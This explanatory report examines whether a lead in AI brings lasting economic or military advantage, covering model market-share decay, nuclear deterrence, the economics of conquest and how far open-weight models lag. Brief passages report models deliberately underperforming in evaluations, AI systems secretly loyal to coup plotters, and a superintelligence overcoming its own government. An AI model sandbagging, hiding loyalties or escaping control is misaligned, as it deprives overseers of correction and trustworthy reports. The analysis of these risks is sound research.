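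Customers for some uses were much more loyal than others. A frontier version lost half of its share of programming work in nine weeks, but took about seven months to lose half of its share of role-play. In translation it lost none during its first year. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by how much customers care about ability. In their model a version's share shrinks at the rate

θ(1 − s)g,

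where θ measures how strongly buyers respond to ability, g is how fast the best models improve in a year, and s is the seller's present share. For the whole marketplace they estimate θ at 2.74 and g at 1.03. A typical version, with a share of less than 2%, therefore loses ground at a rate of about 2.8 a year, which would leave it with 6% of its original share after twelve months. A whole company with 27% of the market would keep only about 13% of its share if it stopped releasing new models for a year.

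These results suggest that a leader cannot rely on a single breakthrough for long. But they concern market share, and the market was growing fast. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the version earned nearly as much at the end of the year as at the start. OpenRouter grew faster than the big AI companies, however, and if its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the version's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

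OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of code. A bank that has tested a model for months and built its systems around it would probably switch more slowly. But a company that runs its own chatbot often moves all its users to a new model the day it is released, so old versions may disappear even faster there than on OpenRouter.

Companies hold their positions much better than their models do, because a company carries its data, methods and equipment over to its next model. When one of the leading companies pulled ahead of the others in ability, its lead shrank by 39% to 50% a year, but its extra revenue did not measurably decline within a year. Only three companies had more than 5% of paid revenue late in the study. So the market looks very competitive for models and much less so for companies. The weaker competition among companies matters more to whether a leader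 can stay in front, since a leader can keep its place by releasing one good model after another, as long as it keeps paying for them.

### Who gets the money

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the price of a given level of ability fell by 71% a year, after adjusting for speed and a few other features. At that rate, work that cost $100 would have cost $29 a year later and about $8 after two years. Companies rarely cut the prices of models already on sale. The fall came from new models that offered more for the money.

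This differs from the simplest textbook case, in which competitors undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of supply. Zhang and colleagues put the typical gross margin at 73%, so only 27 cents of each dollar of sales went on running the model. The companies' main problem is that they soon need a new model, and the most advanced ones cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a model costs $1 billion to train and has a gross margin of 60%, its sales must reach an annual rate of roughly $3 billion within about a month to pay for the training.

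By this measure OpenAI and Anthropic lost money in 2025. Their revenue, after the cost of running the models, was less than the value their models lost during the year. This is true for any split of their spending between particular models and lasting know-how, as long as OpenAI's spending on users who do not pay is counted. If the companies wrote off their models as slowly as the US government's statisticians write off ordinary software, both would show a surplus. Their revenue has grown a lot since 2025, so the result may differ for 2026.

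Much of the money goes to the owners of complementary assets, as Teece would expect. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, made a profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It kept 56 cents of every dollar because its customers had few good alternatives. Part of the rest went abroad to chip factories in Taiwan.

The big cloud companies, which rent out computing power, collect money from the laboratories but spend heavily on equipment. *Fortune* (October 2026), in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...", put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion, and the combined figure for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $520 billion. The profit from this spending depends on how long the chips stay useful. Companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years,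 which some investors think is too long. A firm that buys $6 billion of servers reports a cost of $1 billion a year if they last six years, and $2 billion a year if they last three.

Users seem to have done better than any of these companies. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated from the answers that AI was worth $97 billion to American users in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The main suppliers took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. On these figures, the suppliers received about 7% of the combined $104 billion, before subtracting their own costs.

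That 7% matches Nordhaus's estimate of the share innovators keep at first, probably by coincidence. People find it hard to put a price on a service that many of them get for free, and the $97 billion estimate leaves out most of the benefit to businesses. It also measures what people would lose without any AI. Someone who lost access to the best model could use the second best, so the leader's own contribution was much smaller.

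Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about further improvements to a model. When a company improves its model, users gain value they do not pay for and competitors lose profit, but the competitors' loss is only about three quarters of the users' gain. A further improvement is therefore worth about 17% more to society than to the company that makes it, so companies have too little incentive to invest in better models.

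### If there were only one seller

All of this evidence comes from markets with several sellers. A government could merge its laboratories or let them agree on prices, and they could then charge much more.

Suppose demand follows a straight line, so each additional customer will pay a little less than the one before, and every unit costs the same to supply. Economics textbooks show that a monopolist that charges everyone the same price then keeps half of the value the product could create. Customers get a quarter, and the last quarter is lost because the high price drives some people away. If the monopolist could charge each customer exactly what the product is worth to them, it would keep everything. AI companies can see a lot of what their customers do with the product, so they might come closer to this than most monopolists have.

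A monopolist can charge only for the difference between its product and the best alternative. Suppose the leading company's model does a job worth $1,000 to a customer. A free open-weight model does the job less well, for a result worth $900, and costs $10 to run. The customer is $890 better off using the free model, so will pay at most $110 for the better one. The leader has in one sense created $1,000 of value, but it can collect only about a tenth of that. It could charge more if the open-weight model were much worse or if customers were not allowed to use it.

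A monopolist would also have less reason to improve its products. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of the market, companies that acted together released new models less often than companies that competed. This would save money, but it would give outsiders time to catch up. The study's main model implies that if every company with closed models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share a year to open-weight models that kept improving. A monopoly over AI would therefore last only if the monopolist could also keep good substitutes from customers.

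### Using the best model instead of selling it

A laboratory with a much better model might not sell it at all. It could use the model to design drugs, write software or trade shares, and keep the profits. Prices on OpenRouter would then be a poor measure of the leader's gains.

Teece's argument helps show where this could work. A new drug needs clinical trials, official approval, factories and a way to reach doctors. An AI company without the means to provide these would have to build them or share the profit with a company that had them, much as EMI needed a partner that could serve hospitals. To keep the gains across the whole economy, it would have to build what it lacked in hundreds of industries. Teece thought no company could keep up in all the technologies in a single personal computer.

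Competitors can also copy the results. Teece notes that in the 1940s, American drug companies could sometimes get around a competitor's patent by changing one molecule. Once a design is on sale, it is as easy to copy if an AI invented it as if a person did.

Software and financial trading need fewer complementary assets, so a laboratory could enter them more quickly. Trading profits are limited, though, because most short-term gains are other traders' losses, and traders who always lose will stop trading. Software is a larger opportunity, but the laboratory would be competing with its own customers, who could move to another supplier.

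The most promising use of an unreleased model is probably to develop the next one. The laboratory already owns everything it needs for that, and nobody outside has to see the result. According to Zhang and colleagues, what a company carries over from one model to the next also keeps its value much longer than any single model.

A laboratory could keep much more of the value than its sales reflect if AI research were by far the most valuable use of AI. But it will have to share the gains with the people who work in medicine, manufacturing and other ordinary industries if most of the value is in those industries.

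### Power without profit

Profits may not matter to a government. The United States charges nothing for GPS signals, but its armed forces still benefit greatly from them. A government whose AI companies made no money could still use their models to find weaknesses in enemy computers, design weapons and run its supply lines.

The state also benefits when its citizens do. If American hospitals save money by using AI, the government can tax the resulting higher profits and wages. Ding's theory depends on this kind of gain, since a country that uses a technology widely becomes richer and can afford a stronger army. A government may therefore reasonably care about AI even if it knows that AI companies will keep only 2% of the value.

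But a country could get much of this gain without being in the lead. Suppose that AI raises the leading country's output by 50% and its rival's by 45%, because the rival has slightly worse models. If their economies started at the same size, the leader's would now be only about 3% larger, and an advantage that small would be very unlikely to frighten anyone into starting a war. The rival might even come out ahead if it used its models more widely.

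Military uses can be an exception, because a small difference in ability may decide who wins. If one country's AI finds a serious flaw in widely used software a month before anyone else's does, the country can use that month to break into its rival's systems. Most customers have no such rival to defeat, so they might pay only slightly more for the better model than for the next best. Falling prices and disappearing profits are therefore good evidence that a leader would not keep most of the economic value of AI, but weak evidence about whether a lead could bring military superiority.

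## The view that a winner could not govern what it had won

Even if a lead in AI brought military superiority and rivals did not catch up in time, some writers doubt that the leader could use its weapons to make others obey and gain something worth having from their obedience. A rival with nuclear weapons can destroy the winner's cities however good the winner's army is. A conquered economy may yield little, and the people who run it for the conqueror have aims of their own. The winner may also fail to control the AI that brought it victory.

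### Why nuclear weapons protect the loser

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would restrain even a state with superintelligent AI. Armies once had to defeat an enemy's forces before they could do the most harm to its population. Nuclear missiles can strike the population without defeating those forces first, so a country that has them no longer depends on the size of its army or economy for its safety. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy. In an earlier age it would have needed a strong ally to survive the hostility of a great power. Today the United States, with thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade it and has not been able to stop it from developing nuclear weapons.

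Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which depend on strength and skill, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent, and governments usually care more about their own survival than anyone else cares about removing them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made the same point in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said the US economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the US has very limited influence over Russia on matters that Russia considers vital.

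An AI that merely multiplied the leader's economy would not change this. To do so, it would have to make possible either a first strike that completely disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence against the rival's weapons, and Fearon expects neither.

A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody can rehearse the attack on the real target. AI could simulate it, but the simulation would depend on guesses about things the attacker cannot observe. Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether the resulting estimate of the strike's chance of success was reliable.

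Submarines are especially hard to find. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that they have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in, that radar hardly works through seawater, and that they are so quiet they occasionally collide with each other. If a country has ten at sea and AI gives an attacker an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the attacker gets all ten only 60% of the time, and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

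Launchers on trucks are a more promising target, because AI can search the satellite images and intercepted signals that human analysts have no time to examine. Winter-Levy's colleague Nikita Lalwani pointed out that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads and dummy vehicles. The attacker would then have more objects to track and less confidence in each sighting.

An attacker might get round the problem of finding the weapons by hacking and disabling the networks through which leaders send orders to their nuclear forces. But Fearon argues that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. A worried state could also isolate its systems more thoroughly from outside networks and authenticate its orders with printed tables of random codes. Fearon admits he has no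 answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people inside those systems, though he thinks such an AI would create worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

He considers a perfect defence even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and attackers can surround them with decoys. Even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee a route that a general picks by tossing a coin in private. A missile defence also wouldn't stop bombs delivered in other ways. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could use the same methods to hide small nuclear weapons near its enemy's cities. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

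These arguments are persuasive that a government could not be certain of success, but a reckless one might act on good odds. They also apply only to the few countries that have nuclear weapons or that a nuclear power is willing to defend. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take land from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. It might also help an army take marginal territory from a nuclear power that did not think the territory worth a nuclear war.

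### A window before rivals adapt

All the countermeasures take time. According to Winter-Levy, the critical issue is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. For example, if AI let the leader track a rival's missile trucks within six months, and the rival needed two years to build decoys and change how it moves the trucks, the trucks would be vulnerable for a year and a half.

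A rival might not notice if the leader developed a program that read existing satellite images much better than before. If the leader instead covered the oceans with sensors or built thousands of interceptors, as Aschenbrenner imagines, other countries would see the construction and have time to react. Winter-Levy therefore thinks that a sudden advance in intelligence analysis could give the leader a larger window to act than an industrial build-up would.

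He still sees limits in a very fast transition. Armed forces have to test new systems, change their plans and train people, and they have good reason to be careful when one mistake could start a nuclear war. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe this and be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons because of it. American leaders held back even when they had a nuclear monopoly.

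A leader might try to benefit from the window without attacking. If both sides thought that a first strike would probably succeed, the weaker side's threats would be less convincing, and it might make concessions that it would have refused a year earlier. But the weaker side might also give local commanders authority to launch, or fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Fearon considers this mutual fear more dangerous than a planned surprise attack.

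The possibility of a window before a rival's countermeasures take effect weakens Fearon's case, though he accepts that the speed of those countermeasures would depend on the state's politics and organisations. The window would matter most if the rival had a small arsenal, few submarines and a slow bureaucracy. If the rival already had many submarines at sea, AI would have to make it possible to find almost all of them before their crews noticed anything wrong.

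### Whether conquest pays

If the rival surrendered, the winner would still have to profit from controlling it. Many scholars have thought that modern nationalism prevents this, because strikes, sabotage and armed resistance wipe out the conqueror's gains. The political scientist Peter Liberman disagreed in his 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?* He studied five cases of foreign rule over industrial societies: Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire, the Nazi occupation of western Europe, and the Soviet empire in eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and profit.

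Germany extracted a large share of France's output while occupying it. French payments to Germany came to 19.5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1940, when the occupation lasted only part of the year, according to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006). They rose to about 37% in each of the next two years and 55.5% in 1943. Over the whole occupation they amounted to 111% of a year's pre-war GDP, compared with 25% for the reparations France paid after losing to Germany in 1871. These figures don't count goods that the Germans seized. They also leave the black market out of GDP, so the true percentages were somewhat lower.

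The Germans relied on the French government at Vichy to collect the money. They charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than it cost, and set an exchange rate that overvalued the German currency by about half. The Vichy government raised the money through taxes, loans and the creation of new francs, in roughly equal parts. German buyers spent the francs on French goods, and a French finance inspector later wrote that they always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us".

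Liberman found that France supplied only about half of the income that Germany took from occupied western Europe, and that the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up a larger share of their own income than France did. Scherner and White report estimates in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. Money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. The Germans mobilised resources more thoroughly in the richer occupied countries than in the poorer ones, which fits Liberman's view that modern economies are good targets.

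Liberman's overall estimate was that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. Alex Danchev's review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), objected that this is a very narrow way to measure profit, because it leaves out the cost of the war itself and of the enemies that conquest creates. Germany and Japan got a great deal out of the countries they occupied, but their conquests brought in opponents who defeated them. Liberman acknowledged those costs himself. For AI, the objection applies only if other countries can still resist, since a leader strong enough to defeat every possible coalition would avoid the costs that ruined earlier conquerors. Nuclear weapons matter here too, because they could let other countries resist.

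### Harder things to seize

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, Brooks (1999) makes a different criticism, that countries which resist fiercely are hard to conquer and so seldom appear in a study of occupations. The Nazis might have found Britain much harder to exploit than France, for example. Liberman's only case after 1945, Soviet rule in eastern Europe, is also his weakest. One estimate put the cost of the Soviet empire as high as 3% of the Soviet Union's national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that cost in eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that put subsidies to the east European allies at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

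Brooks also thinks that rich economies have changed in ways that make them less useful to a conqueror, even if nobody resists. A conqueror can take away grain or machinery, but many modern machines are worth much less without the people who know how to run them. Investors will not risk money on new products if the new ruler may confiscate the profits, and a foreign conqueror cannot credibly promise not to. An overseer can count the sacks that a farm worker carries, but cannot easily tell whether a programmer is working. Close supervision also tends to discourage new ideas. The damage compounds over time. A country that grows by 1% a year instead of 3% is about a third poorer after twenty years than it would have been.

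Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that takes a country with a car industry may capture only a gearbox factory, because the engines and bodies come from elsewhere. It could buy the missing parts or build new factories, but both cost money. The foreign company that used to buy the gearboxes would soon look for another supplier. Money is even easier to move. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces searched the banks' computers and found that the money had already gone abroad electronically.

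Brooks thinks none of these arguments is decisive, and he has no modern occupation to test them on. But they are a good reason not to assume the French figures would apply to a rich country today.

### What an AI economy would be worth to a conqueror

An economy run by AI would resemble Liberman's cases in some ways and Brooks's in others. Data centres, power stations and robot factories stay where they are, like the mines and steelworks that earlier conquerors took. AI workers cannot emigrate or strike for nationalist reasons, at least if their training has made them indifferent to who employs them. A conqueror who captured a model intact might not need the population's cooperation.

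An invader might not capture the model intact. The owners could copy the weights to another country and erase the originals long before soldiers arrived, much as the Kuwaiti banks moved their cash. They could also train the model to work badly for strangers. The supply chain for AI hardware is as scattered as anything Brooks describes, so a conqueror of Taiwan or the Netherlands would own only one stage of production, and the fighting could easily wreck it.

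A bigger difference is that the winner would have little use for the population's skills. Brooks's conqueror wants the knowledge in people's heads, but a winner whose AI was better than any human expert would already have more knowledge at home than it could seize abroad. It would want land, minerals and energy more, as conquerors did before knowledge mattered most. A small force can guard a copper mine much more easily than it can supervise a research laboratory.

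An AI economy could make a conquered country easier to exploit, because most of Brooks's obstacles concern human work. It would also remove one reason occupiers have had to keep the population fed and reasonably content. But a country whose economy was growing very fast could probably buy minerals for much less than a war would cost. The economic case for conquest would become strong only when the winner's factories needed more land and energy than other countries would sell.

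### Ruling through other people

Germany got so much from France because French ministers and officials did much of the work. That arrangement saved the Germans money but limited what they could know. In the Netherlands, for example, farmers hid from the authorities production equal to about 20–25% of agricultural output, according to research that Scherner and White cite. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a ruler (the principal) depends on agents who know more than the ruler does and have different interests.

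Fearon thinks this kind of problem would slow down even a superintelligent planner. An AI might have a brilliant idea for using swarms of drones, but somebody would still have to build the factories, choose the suppliers, train the units and settle thousands of small conflicts between departments, each with its own preferences and private information. Even with a better plan, people may not tell the truth about what they know. Economists have proved that no general method of collective decision can give everyone a reason to report their preferences honestly, unless it is dictatorial or considers only two options.

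The theorem is less of an obstacle to conquest than it may seem, because a conqueror need not care about people's preferences and may accept a dictatorial method. A lack of local knowledge is a more practical problem. A foreign governor who wants to collect taxes needs to know who owns what, and one who wants to find rebels needs people willing to name them. Winter-Levy pointed out to Rodriguez that the United States had an unquestionable technological advantage in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost after years of trying to impose its political preferences. But the United States was not trying to exterminate its opponents or extract as much as possible, so these wars are weak evidence about what a completely ruthless winner could do.

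A ruler also depends on soldiers. An army strong enough to crush a rebellion is strong enough to remove the government, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow, and the attempt collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Even a dictator has to keep many armed people on his side, which usually means sharing money and power with them.

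### Replacing the people a ruler needs

AI might remove this dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that Fearon cites, describes how the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military commander could use AI to seize a country. The conspirators might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obeyed one person, or with systems whose loyalty stayed hidden until later. Robots and drones could then carry out the kind of orders that the troops in Moscow refused.

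Ordinary coups need the cooperation, or at least the silence, of many people, any of whom might warn the government. A coup that used a widely deployed military AI model secretly loyal to the plotters would need far fewer people. That loyalty would be hard to hide from competent inspectors with full access to the training process, but a small group at the top of a laboratory might control that access.

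AI could also help a government that already has police and soldiers. Martin Beraja and three colleagues tested this with Chinese data in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 incidents of political unrest. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

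Officials buy most of the cameras where they expect trouble, so it is hard to tell from this alone whether the cameras worked. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how many people come out to protest but not how worried the police are. Weather that usually favoured protests led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts produced about 49% more software in the following two years than before. This is at odds with Brooks's expectation that close control discourages innovation, at least in an industry that sells the tools used for control.

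The result is indirect, and it comes from a strong state that was watching its own citizens in its own language. A foreign conqueror would start with fewer records and informers. But Brooks himself thinks Liberman was right about the general direction. Another scholar had argued that a modern economy needs computers, photocopiers and foreign contacts, and that these would also help rebels organise. Liberman replied that cameras, microphones and data banks do more for the police than for their opponents. AI can now transcribe and search any number of conversations, so a conqueror no longer needs a large staff to listen to them.

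How much this helps a winner depends on timing. Someone has to build, transport and repair the robots before they can replace an army, and until then a ruler still depends on human workers and soldiers, who can foresee being replaced. A group that seized its own country would take over a working police force, tax office and set of records. It would need millions of machines to govern a large foreign country in the same way, and the inhabitants could attack them. AI-enabled coups are therefore a more immediate danger at home than abroad, and a leading actor could lose what it had won to a faction inside its own government.

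### Controlling the winner's own AI

Replacing officials with AI does not remove the principal–agent problem if the AI has aims of its own. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corentin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that governments race because they expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to overcome every rival. An AI that powerful might also overcome the government that built it, especially if the race had left little time for safety work. In that case, no human would hold the value it created.

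Developers do not fully control even the systems they have now. In published evaluations, some models have underperformed on purpose. A dictator would have good reason to worry that such a model, if ordered to track down dissidents, might pretend to obey while doing the job poorly, as a reluctant clerk might. In one respect the risk would be worse than with human officials, who differ enough that a ruler can usually find some who are loyal, because a government that runs on a million copies of one model could lose all of them at once for the same reason.

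An AI deliberately doing badly on a test falls far short of one taking over a country, and developers may get much better at controlling AI. If they do, the winner would keep control of what it had won, but the same methods would also make AI more obedient to a would-be dictator. An AI that reliably refuses to help with a coup protects everyone else from the winner only as long as the winner cannot retrain it.

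### A world government by accident

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) assumes that developers will learn to control their AI, and argues that the first project to build AGI might become the world's government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide which rules the AI follows and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then also control whatever the AI built.

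If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly all of the economy, build an army of machines and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The project could choose whether to share its power, for instance by publishing the model.

According to Forethought, whether a leading AI project could end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could try to restrain a government project by threatening war or by withholding parts of the chip supply chain until they got a copy of the model. An alliance that contained the whole supply chain would be harder to restrain.

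The note, which is presented as unfinished work, tentatively recommends a temporary arrangement under a coalition of democracies. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Countries outside the coalition would get a large part of the benefits and credible guarantees of their independence. Each member would therefore keep much less than a single winner might hope to take.

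Forethought and Fearon disagree mainly about whether the winner could disarm its rivals. Forethought treats this as plausible after a large enough intelligence explosion. Fearon thinks the discussion stops being useful once people are free to assume AI can do anything physics allows. He adds that if an AI could control everyone, racing for it would make little sense, because no citizen could safely trust even their own government with that power.

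Fearon is more convincing about the first years after AGI, when the winner would still depend on existing forces, factories and people. His argument applies less to a superintelligence that had been improving for a decade, because some of the limits he describes come from how slowly human organisations work. But the winner would first have to survive those early years, facing nuclear rivals with good reason to object.

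### Dominance without direct rule

A leader could benefit from a country without governing it. The threat of losing access to the leader's models might make countries without nuclear weapons or advanced AI accept bad terms of trade, host military bases or vote as the leader wished. Their own governments would collect taxes and police the streets, as the Vichy government did in France, so the leader would not need an occupying army.

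Nuclear rivals would give up less. In Fearon's auction they can outbid the leader on anything essential to them, but they may not be willing to risk nuclear war over a tariff, a patent or a small island. Winning many such disputes could be worth a good deal. The leader would have to choose them carefully, since a rival that loses every small dispute may start to treat the next one as essential.

The leader could also claim things that nobody owns yet. Forethought mentions that the first project to develop superintelligence might take control of resources in space and keep everyone else out. Mines on the Moon or the asteroids would have no inhabitants to govern, so nobody there would resist or hide output. The main dangers to the leader would be rivals on Earth who rejected the claim and could shoot down its rockets, and machines too far away to supervise closely.

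## How far behind followers are and how they catch up

All three views depend on how long a leader has abilities that its rivals lack. During 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were usually two to six months behind the best commercial models on public tests, and as much as ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Even the smaller gap can take a long time to close.

### Lag and catch-up time

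Calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, while catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) shows that a follower can have a short calendar lag but a long catch-up time.

A follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader. In the simplest version of Gan's model, research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G. A follower that is keeping pace with the leader has a calendar lag of

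G / (a + δG),

and if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale of ability. The follower's own research adds half a point a month, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month, which is one point at first. The follower then improves by 1.5 points a month, and at that pace it is 6.7 months behind. If the leader stops, copying adds less as the gap narrows, so the follower takes four months to make up the first five points and another seven to make up the last five.

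A lag can also last for years. As long as the leader in this example also gains 1.5 points a month, the gap stays at 10 points. The follower would slow down if the gap narrowed, because it would have less to copy, and speed up if the gap widened. It can stay about seven months behind indefinitely, even though its own research is only a third as fast as the leader's.

Gan also works out a fuller version, in which progress speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. In this version, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months. Catch-up time therefore depends heavily on how fast the follower could progress without copying anyone. The six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time come from a scenario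 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for any real pair of countries.

### What the tests show

The published figures measure how long after the leader reaches a level of capability a follower matches it. Most compare closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No leading developer has stopped advancing, so nobody has measured how long followers would take to catch up with one that did.

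*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's parameters were released. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026.

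The best open-weight model overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its parameters came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures from release days make followers look closest.

The research group Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed models between January and late May 2026. Its earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level unless the closed model was better by more than the statistical uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose from four months to six.

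In September, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks models can finish. It campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch AI's.

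The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on a general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how well the same model carries out cyberattacks. It was four months behind on short tasks that each test one skill, and nearly seven months behind in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI has fewer of these network tests and treats them as weaker evidence, but they are closer to what a real attacker would have to do.

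Other specialised tests also show longer lags. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyberattacks. Open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

An index can also make followers look closer to the leader if it gives heavy weight to what they do best. Kimi K3 ranked first among models for the web pages they code and third on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*. Suppose a follower is two months behind in coding and eight months behind in everything else, with steady progress in both. An index that is 80% coding would show a lag of about three months, and one that is 20% coding would show about seven.

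Developers can also train a model on test questions, or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares results from 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Part of the difference may instead arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores.

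The LessWrong analysis found that the gap had grown since January 2025, while AISI found that the gap in cyber ability, which was between six and ten months in 2025, had narrowed. Both could be right, since AISI measured only cyber ability.

These comparisons exclude models that laboratories keep to themselves, so the true lag is longer if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. The figures also describe gaps that followers have already closed. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

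Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) points out that only ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). General benchmarks also don't settle a claim about cyberattacks. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap in cyber abilities is at the lower end of Amodei's range.

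### Papers, hints and people

The easiest way to copy a method is to read about it, but leading laboratories now publish much less than they did. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023). Followers that release open-weight models disclose more about their methods, and the leaders can learn from them too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore concludes that the spread of ideas does not favour followers much.

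A laboratory that publishes nothing about its methods still reveals that something works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved after one had shown it was possible. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each costs $20 million to test. It will spend an average of $110 million to find the one that works. If a competitor's product shows which idea works, it needs to spend only $20 million.

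OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1, which matched some of o1's scores. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. A training run can take about three months even when a company knows what to do, so DeepSeek cannot have lost much time. In another case, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

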